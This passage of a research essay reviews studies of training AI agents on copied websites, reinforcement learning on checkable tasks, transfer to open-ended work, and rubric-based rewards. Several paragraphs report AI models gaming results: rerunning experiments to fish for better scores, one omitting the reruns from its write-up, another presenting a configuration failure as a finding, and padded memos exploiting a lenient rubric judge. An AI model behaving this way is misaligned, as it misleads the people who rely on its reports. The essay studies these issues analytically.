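The researchers then trained two small models on 97 of the copies. They used rejection fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate their own successful attempts at the tasks, rather than reinforcement learning. On 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks, run on live websites that the researchers had kept out of the training, Qwen3-4B improved from 13.2 to 20.5 percent and Llama 3.2 3B from 11.4 to 24.6 percent. On a shorter version of WebArena, Qwen improved from 7.9 to 13.9 percent and Llama from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

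So skills learned on the copies carry over to real websites, at least for small models that started with low scores, but the benefit was uneven. Qwen3-4B got worse at the hardest live tasks, falling from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Llama did almost as well on the live sites (24.1 percent) when trained on existing collections of web tasks instead of the copies, which Chae and colleagues attribute to overlap between those collections and the test. Their copies also leave out payment, the last step of Patel's checkout.

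In a second experiment, the researchers copied individual WebArena sites and trained a model on a single copy in repeated rounds. The model kept improving, and it improved more than with an earlier method in which a model practised on the original site and another model judged its attempts. A company could use the same approach to prepare a model for the application its staff use most.

### Reinforcement learning on 94 mock applications

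*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a much larger collection of 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of them mock web applications and 16 desktop programs.

Three agents build each mock application. The first studies the real product through web research and screenshots and writes a specification. The second writes the application. The third clicks on every button and field, checks the results against the specification, and sends the second a list of differences. They repeat this without human help until the application matches the specification.

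The training software can inspect, set and reset the contents of every mock application. The same mail program can therefore start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Each attempt has its own session, so many attempts can share one application without changes made in one appearing in another.

Writing the checker is harder. If one agent both sets up a task and writes its checker, the checker tends to look for traces of the set-up procedure instead of testing whether the task has been done. Wang and colleagues divide the work between two agents. One prepares two virtual machines (simulated computers), with the task not yet done on the first and correctly done on the second. The other sees the task and both machines but not the first agent's scripts, and writes a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. The two agents keep working until the program can distinguish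 the two machines. Several language models then vote on the quality of the task, and a strong model attempts the task to confirm that it can be done.

The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks. They first trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had them practise with a variant of group-relative training.

| Benchmark | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
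|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 54.5 → 62.1 | 62.2 → 72.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 40.8 → 44.5 | 54.0 → 56.0 |

The smaller model scored about 53 percent on OSWorld-Verified after the imitation stage, slightly below its starting score, so its improvement came from the reinforcement learning. Results improved with the number of tasks across runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with no sign of levelling off.

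The gains on websites are small for a project that built 94 web applications. WebArena's sites were not among the 94, but they are also self-hosted copies, so the result doesn't show that the skills carry over to live sites. Most of the benefit appeared on the desktop benchmark, which includes office and programming software of the kind the models had practised with. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once, so a difference of two points could be partly due to chance.

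They also emphasise varied environments, but their own comparison, which used imitation alone, only moderately supports this. Spreading 3,000 example attempts over 80 applications instead of ten helped a little, but doubling the number of attempts across the same 80 applications helped considerably more.

### How faithful the copies are

A website generated for a model to practise on can look right but have defects that make some tasks impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 generated websites and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, such as broken links or contradictory prices. Only 48.6 percent of the tasks were possible, so a model would fail about half of them however well it acted. A program that found and repaired defects raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8 percent.

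Repairing defects doesn't make a copy realistic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mock applications lack real login procedures, network delays, request limits and rare server errors. *WebHarbor* reports that CUA-Gym's copy of Amazon fills the product slots with generic pictures of scenery. WebHarbor's own copies contain an average of 1,320 images each, but making them took 57 contributors about five months. Human reviewers checked each site two or three times, spending an hour or two each time. In a pilot with 26 sites, coding agents had left visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow functions in 14.

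Other developers combine copied websites with other training data, or don't try to copy particular websites. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built only six copies, including an email service and a calendar, and put each through three to five rounds of human review. The copies supplied about 13 percent of the training data, compared with 60 percent from the live web. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Apple had a coding agent generate thousands of different websites and 10,000 tasks, which gave them variety without the work of closely matching a real site.

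Patel's description of copies as labour-intensive was therefore already out of date for rough copies when he wrote it. It was still fair for faithful copies, although any large laboratory could pay for a few hours of review per site.

### The scores since 2025

OSWorld-Verified tests models on 369 Linux desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the benchmark's maintainers have verified. The table lists some of the best results for general-purpose models working without extra tools.

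| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The human baseline is 72.4 percent, according to gentic.news, which tracks benchmark results. Kimi K2.6 passed it in April 2026, and Holo3, a model specialised in computer use, reached 80.4 percent that month. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.4 percent by June.

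These tasks are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) introduced a much harder benchmark, with 31 self-hosted websites and tasks that usually involve at least two applications. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

The benchmark has two scores. As Epoch AI explains, tasks average about 27 weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that a model passes, while full completion counts only the tasks on which it passes all of them. The two scores can differ widely. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would fully complete only 0.95^27, or about 25 percent, of the tasks.

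| Model or agent | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Opus 4.8 had the best result when the benchmark came out. Its partial score includes full marks for the 20.6 percent of tasks it completed, so it averaged about 43 percent on the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only a partial score, on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, another site that collects benchmark results, lists the figures for Sai and Fable 5.1. Those two have similar partial scores to Astra and complete 28 and 42 percent of tasks, so Astra's completion rate is probably near that range. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for Fable 5.1, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

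Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was last updated on September 3 and doesn't cover models released since. *WebHarbor*'s November results are more recent, but its tasks are shorter, with a limit of 30 steps. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7 percent of them according to programmed checks and 95.4 percent according to an AI judge. The 4-billion-weight model trained on the copies passed 30.0 percent according to the programmed checks.

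### Other reasons for the lag

Patel himself mentions two other possible causes. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and video fills the context quickly, at about a million tokens an hour.

Awadallah and colleagues point out that step-by-step recordings of people carrying out computer tasks are not readily available online and are slow and expensive to make. Models also had trouble finding the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate an item in a screenshot, OpenAI reports scores of 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, and 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months later.

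Long visual inputs make training resource-intensive even without video. Gao and colleagues report that saving a high-resolution screenshot at every step uses a lot of memory. Each action also takes seconds because the software must wait for the screen to change, and the model's processors may sit idle meanwhile. In response, they ran more than 200 desktops at once and kept training while slow attempts finished. Awadallah and colleagues gave their models only the three most recent screenshots and a record of earlier thoughts and actions.

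Nobody has compared these causes with Patel's in a single experiment, but desktop software provides a partial test. A developer can run a spreadsheet program in a virtual machine, copy the machine and restore it after every attempt, without interference from a company's bot detection. OSWorld worked this way in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 still completed only 44 percent of the tasks on OSWorld's successor in July 2025, so an inability to reset the software can't explain the lag there.

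A shortage of tasks and checkers is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one task with its starting state and checker. When they gave the same model more tasks, its score rose, although the visual material it had seen in pretraining stayed the same. This supports Patel's broader view that models lacked opportunities to practise. But desktop software was always easy to reset, and models lacked practice there because nobody had written enough tasks.

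### Was progress slow?

By June 2026, "slow" was no longer a fair description on short tasks. The best scores on OSWorld-Verified had almost doubled in eleven months and were well above the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent on it and 88.6 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks measure different things, but these scores don't suggest that computer use was far behind coding. Patel had a better case on long tasks, since the best model completed only about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0. Even so, the best partial score on that benchmark rose from 55 to 78 percent by early September.

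His prediction has come true in that AI learned to build usable copies and computer use improved greatly, but it's much less clear that the copies caused the improvement. The leading laboratories haven't published how much of their training uses copies. Scores also rose by 19 points between July and October 2025, before any of the studies described here, although developers may already have had private copies. In the published experiments, training on copies raised models' scores by two to 21 points on websites they hadn't practised on. Most of those models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the gains don't show how much copies helped the leading models.

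A lack of resets doesn't fully explain the failures on OSWorld 2.0 either, because developers can reset its environments. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the models rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. They lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. More practice on long tasks might correct these habits, but each attempt takes a long time. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, nearly three times as long as an average attempt in Du and colleagues' coding run.

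## How far training on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Patel's argument leans on the premise he is least sure of, that skills from checkable tasks won't carry over far enough to the rest of human work. Researchers call this carry-over transfer: a model that trains on one kind of task gets better at another kind that the training left out. The word covers several different things. A model that has practised mathematics problems might improve at

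- another subject with checkable answers, such as programming;
- open-ended answers, such as advice for a teacher who is planning a science project;
- longer tasks, such as a two-day calculation after practice on ten-minute ones;
- real work, such as a research project where part of the job is deciding what to do.

Training on checkable tasks might carry over to other subjects, open-ended answers, long tasks or real work, and a model could manage one of these and fail at the rest. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the first two. For long tasks and real work, most of the evidence comes from finished commercial models and is much harder to interpret.

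### Other checkable subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will output without running it). They trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, and a seventh on all 18,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six subjects.

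The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The middle column averages the gains of the five copies that each trained on one other subject.

| Subject tested | Trained on the same subject | Trained on another subject (average) | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Programming | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
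| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

Training on other subjects greatly improved the model's mathematics scores. Science problems alone raised them by 16.5 points, almost as much as mathematics problems did. Scores on logic puzzles hardly improved unless the model trained on logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference. The pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any subject could draw out that knowledge. It included far fewer logic puzzles, so the model had to train on them directly.

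The results only partly fit this explanation. Training on other subjects improved performance on tables about as much as on programming, although the explanation treats tables as unfamiliar. Science improved more after training on any of the other five subjects than after training on science itself. A noisy reward may partly explain this, since science is the only subject in which a small model checks the answers.

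The last column, which shows the copy trained on everything, matters most for the laboratories' bet. That copy did about as well in each subject as the specialist, so the variety did very little harm. But it had six times as many problems to practise on, and if varied practice built a general problem solver, we might expect it to beat the specialists clearly. It did so only in science, with a smaller lead in mathematics.

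Cheng and colleagues also found that choosing problems by difficulty improved results in the training subject but harmed transfer to other subjects. So the filtering that makes training more efficient may also narrow what the model learns.

Yin and colleagues report much more transfer from mathematics to code. After practice on competition mathematics, their model rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, whereas the Guru copy trained on mathematics gained only 2.6 points in programming. Some of the larger gain probably has little to do with programming skill. A model twice the size in the same study rose from 32.9 to 87.2 percent after the same practice, but it is unlikely to have started out so much worse at programming. Both were base models, fresh from pretraining. Such models often fail to present answers in the form a test requires, and practice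 on almost any task with a required format can fix that.

### Open-ended answers

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change both the prompts and how answers are scored. Yin and colleagues varied these separately. Their main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same optimiser, with 5,000 prompts each.

The prompts came from one of three pools or a mixture of them. The first pool held competition mathematics, the second held web questions with reference answers on many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, and the third held ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a checker or a reward model provided the reward.

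AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measured open-ended quality. In both, a judge model compares the answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, because judge models tend to pick longer answers. MATH500 and AIME consist of competition maths problems, and AIME is much harder.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
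|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

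Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved the model's open-ended answers a lot, even though the training included no chat requests and checked only the final answer. A copy of the model trained to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions showed no such improvement, scoring only 5.2 on AlpacaEval and 25.5 on Arena-Hard.

Training directly on chat requests helped far more than training on checkable tasks, even when there were many more checkable tasks. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions, scored 30.3 and 65.0, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing only the reward on the mathematics prompts didn't help much either. The large gains required both a reward model and prompts whose answers could vary in quality.

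Transfer from chat to mathematics was almost complete. The copy trained on chat requests, only 4.4 percent of which concerned mathematics or statistics, came within a point of the mathematics-trained copy on MATH500. A smaller run with about 1,000 chat requests reached 76.4. Mathematics training kept a small lead only on AIME. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself give higher scores to correct reasoning.

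The gain from mathematics practice, as a share of the gain from direct practice on chat requests, is a useful measure of how much of the open-ended gain was real. Yin and colleagues report enough to calculate this share for three starting models.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval gain: mathematics / chat | Share | Arena-Hard gain: mathematics / chat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.6 / 56.9 | 45% | 37.7 / 52.9 | 71% |
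| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.4 / 49.4 | 43% | 23.4 / 39.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.5 / 14.3 | 17% | 1.2 / 19.9 | 6% |

The Llama model is the only one of the three that already knew how to follow instructions, and its open-ended answers barely benefited from mathematics. This is a warning about the larger shares in the first two rows. About a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the length limit, and mathematics practice cut this to 3 percent. A model that stops rambling will win many more comparisons without having become a better adviser. (The Llama model also gained only three points on MATH500, so it had less improvement to carry over.)

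Another experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they trained the model on chat first and mathematics second, the mathematics stage lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 and left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. When they trained it on mathematics first and chat second, it scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best of all the small runs, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

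So training on checkable problems carries over only partly to open-ended answers. Much of that transfer may come early, while a model is still learning to answer requests in an orderly way, a stage commercial models passed long ago.

The experiment has other limits. The largest model had 8 billion weights, and no run used the extended reasoning that leading models rely on. Training responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, and every task was a single reply, so the experiment didn't test planning or recovery from mistakes. Another model judged the quality of the responses. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked training directly on chat higher, but its scores were much lower than the first judge's (21.9 instead of 61.2 on AlpacaEval). It didn't score the untrained model, so the estimated gain from training on mathematics comes from only one judge.

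### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training on a thousand chat requests can raise a model's mathematics score by five points, the model could presumably already do much of that mathematics, but unreliably. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than draw out abilities a model already has. If it doesn't, transfer can't take a model much beyond what it learned in pretraining.

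The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts (its pass@1). Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts (its pass@32) is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81 percent. Training that raises pass@1 to 50 percent raises pass@32 only to nearly 100 percent. An improvement that is large for one attempt and small for many therefore suggests greater reliability. Solving problems that the base model never solves in a great many attempts suggests that the trained model has learned something new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues treated pass@k as the boundary of a model's reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues list their paper among several that concluded that reinforcement learning mostly draws out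 what a model already knows.

Yin and colleagues computed pass@k on 90 AIME problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Web questions, checker | 12.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 21.8% | 36.7% |

Training on mathematics almost doubled the success rate on a single attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 35 of the 90 problems and the untrained one solved 30. Most of the gain is therefore in reliability, although the trained models solved more problems at every number of attempts tested.

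The lead disappears on the 2026 exam, which took place after Qwen3's release and so can't have been in its pretraining data. With 32 attempts, the untrained model solved 11 of the exam's 30 problems, the copy trained on mathematics solved nine, and the copy trained on chat solved eight. A difference of two or three problems could easily be chance, but these results don't support the idea that this training added new abilities.

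Cheng and colleagues found a different pattern on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Their two Guru models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, solved puzzles that their base models failed to solve even with many attempts. Results on other tasks varied with the task, model size and the settings used to generate answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills where pretraining offered little practice. The hints in *Max Out GRPO Signal* likewise helped models learn from problems they had almost never solved.

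The dispute is partly about words. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in some sense a base model can already produce even a proof of a famous conjecture. If training raises the success rate from one in a billion attempts to one in two, calling this "more reliable" is technically correct but rather misleading, because nobody could run the billion attempts.

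The short training runs in these studies are also a poor guide to what much longer ones can do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* describes one of these results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. It is hard to believe that a base model would have produced it in any feasible number of attempts. OpenAI hasn't published how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute,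 but a low limit on what training can add to a model now looks very unlikely.

### From short tasks to long ones

Patel suspects that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but his evidence is Amodei's remark about context length. That remark concerns the length of the text rather than the length of the task, so it doesn't cover a model that strays from its goal after three days of work. For example, answering one question about a thousand-page contract takes a long context but very little work, while the computer-use models that Awadallah and colleagues trained keep only three screenshots and a record of earlier steps, however long the task goes on.

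A better test is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A rough version of this test is possible using OpenAI's November 2026 estimates for the research tasks its staff give to agents, as reported by The Rundown AI.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its success rate on six-hour tasks should be the square of its rate on three-hour tasks, because each six-hour task is like two three-hour tasks in a row. That would be 5 percent in March and 21 percent in October. The actual rates were well above this in both months. The success rate also grew more on the longer tasks, rising by a factor of 2.7 compared with two on the shorter ones.

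These figures don't suggest that ability collapses on longer tasks, but they are weak evidence, because researchers may hand over only the long tasks that suit an agent, and three and six hours are only the midpoints of the ranges. Human help may also have contributed to these successes. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

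The evaluation group METR tracks the same ability with a benchmark that measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling every four months.

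Developers have also been training models on longer tasks, so this may not be transfer from short ones. Attempts in Du and colleagues' coding run grew from 47 to 83 turns, and larger laboratories can afford far longer ones. The record counts against Patel's fear that models can't learn to do long tasks, but it doesn't show whether they learned from short ones, which is what matters for work too long to practise.

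### Real research work

AI research is the best-documented case of real work by leading models, because the laboratories that build them measure it in-house. It includes both tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, and tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a research question.

OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed. The rise could reflect better models or researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Staff still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, although Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

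Whether a task can be checked doesn't fully explain how well agents do it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. Developers can test and time inference code, so it should be among the easier kinds of work to train on. Something else, perhaps the complexity of the existing code, must be holding the agents back there.

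Other evaluations point more directly to a weakness in models' judgement. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models performed on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to catch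 that mistake before the work was of any use, so the 65 percent figure greatly overstates how much of the job the models could do.

Epoch has also tested models on a complete piece of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Their methods were judged against a technique people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

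On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. The reruns look like reward hacking, and years of training to raise scores might well lead a model to behave this way, though nobody has traced the behaviour to that training.

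Newer models that probably knew the paper from pretraining did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of the human method, which its write-up never mentioned. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Narayanan, a computer scientist who describes this as his group's research, says it showed limitations in creativity and judgement, among other things. He gives these limitations little weight in his predictions because he thinks models could overcome them in the near future.

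### Why proofs came first

It seems strange that AI can prove the Unique Games Conjecture but can't invent a modest improvement to a training method. The obvious explanation is that proofs can be checked. A proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject millions of attempted proofs by checking every step. Mathematics without a formal check is less reliable. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day after a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker rejects, undermined an argument.

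But Epoch's task was also checkable, since a program measured how well each new method worked. The difference was that each check took a lot of computing. Testing one idea meant training a model, and 3,000 hours of computing allowed only a limited number of training runs. Random variation between runs also made the results harder to interpret. In Patel's terms, the task was verifiable but not very grindable, and the result fits his argument better than the simpler view that AI succeeds wherever a program can score the results.

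One weakness of this comparison is that OpenAI's proofs came from an internal model, while Epoch tested public models that were already behind the newest ones when it published. Mathematics also needs no equipment and has a vast written record, so it would suit language models even without reinforcement learning.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. A growing gap between checkable and open-ended work would be another reason for AI's effects to lag behind its benchmark scores. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's November update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement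 than at coding.

Models clearly do worse on open-ended work than on checkable tasks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), roughly measures one version of this gap. It compares the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark implies for equally capable models. The benchmark's figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from a broader index of model ability, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but a measurement error would have to be enormous to remove the difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmark predict.

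It is harder to tell whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing, because the two have no common scale. If a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 50 to 95 percent while its research plans go from useless to mediocre, nobody can say which improvement is larger. Models are also getting better at open-ended work. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

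The choice of tasks also tends to make the gap look permanent. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping the tasks that models master, scores on the remaining ones will stay low however much the models improve. Narayanan similarly expects people to hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the hard-to-formalise work in between, so "open-ended" would increasingly mean whatever AI can't yet do.

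### Separating transfer from direct training

If next year's models write much better research plans, their scores alone won't show why. Skills from mathematics and code may have carried over to planning, as the laboratories are betting, or a laboratory may have hired scientists to write thousands of research plans and mark the models' attempts.

Developers probably often train models directly on open-ended work. The introduction to *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with one of the company's researchers, describes reinforcement learning as moving from mathematics and coding competitions into "messy, real-world work". Developers can score such work with reward models or written lists of criteria. Laboratories rarely publish what they train on, and pretraining can also confuse the results, as it did in Epoch's test, where the newer models already knew about the paper. A low score could mean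 that skills don't transfer, or only that the model hasn't had enough practice to develop skills that could transfer.

An experiment could separate these explanations if it extended Yin and colleagues' design to longer work and stronger models. It would start from a model that already follows instructions well, to avoid counting better formatting as transfer. The researchers would choose a field of open-ended work, such as designing evaluations, and keep it out of the later training altogether, including the training of any reward model. They would then train five copies with the same amount of computing:

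1. One practises checkable tasks in a few environments.
2. One makes the same number of attempts spread over hundreds of environments.
3. One practises checkable tasks in those same hundreds of environments, but none that would take a person more than half an hour.
4. One practises the chosen field directly, with experts scoring its work.
5. One practises checkable tasks with random rewards.

The copy with random rewards is a needed control because, as Cheng and colleagues note, earlier studies got better answers out of models even with wrong or random labels. Any gain this copy makes is not evidence that the checker taught the model anything. Experts would then compare the copies' work on tasks that take from half an hour to several days, without knowing which copy produced which work. All the copies would need training on texts long enough for the longest test, so that a failure caused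 by a mismatch in context length isn't mistaken for a failure to generalise.

The key result would be the share of the gain from direct practice that checkable practice also produces, after subtracting the gain from random rewards. If the bet is right, this share should be high for the copy with hundreds of environments and keep rising as researchers add more. If Patel is right, it should level off well short of 100 percent, as it seemed to for the 230,000 checkable questions in Yin and colleagues' comparison. The copy limited to half-hour tasks would test his suspicion about long work without relying on Amodei's remark.

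Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs took only about 20 to 27 hours on GPUs, so a university could afford a small version of the experiment. The experts' time would cost more than the computing. But a result from a small model might not hold for a leading one, and only the AI laboratories can run the experiment at that scale.

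## Rewards for work that no program can check

If practice on checkable tasks carries over only partly to open-ended work, a developer can train the model on open-ended work directly. Yin and colleagues' model improved most at chat when it practised on chat requests. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and no program can score a memo or a research plan. The main alternative sources of scores are reward models, rubrics, models that compare answers, the likelihood the model assigns to a known good answer, and records of how real work turned out.

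### Reward models and rubrics

The reward models used in RLHF learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between them predicts which answer people prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If both answers have the same score, the formula gives A a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A scores two points more, the chance is 88 percent. A reward model needs many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it tends to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. The model also returns a single number without reasons, so the developer can't easily see what it is rewarding.

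A rubric makes the reasons explicit. It is a list of criteria for one particular request, each with a weight. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

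Suppose a charity wants a memo on whether to close one of its two warehouses. The table shows a rubric for the memo and a lenient judge's decisions on two drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain draft | Padded draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives the yearly cost of each option | 5 | Met | Met |
| Names the main risk and says how to reduce it | 4 | Not met | Met |
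| Compares delivery times under each option | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 3 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | 20 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The padded draft adds two sentences to the plain one. One says that the main risk is disruption, which the charity will manage carefully, and the other says that delivery times should be broadly similar. Neither would help anyone decide, but the memo gains seven points for them and loses only three for an unsupported claim. In a group of seven plain drafts and one padded one, the padded draft would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures, so training would strongly reinforce the padding.

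A strict judge would reject both sentences and give the padded draft 10/20, or 0.50. But even a strict judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. A ten-page memo that meets all five criteria scores 1.00 even if the recommendation is on page nine, because no criterion covers length. And without the charity's accounts, the judge can't tell whether the costs are right.

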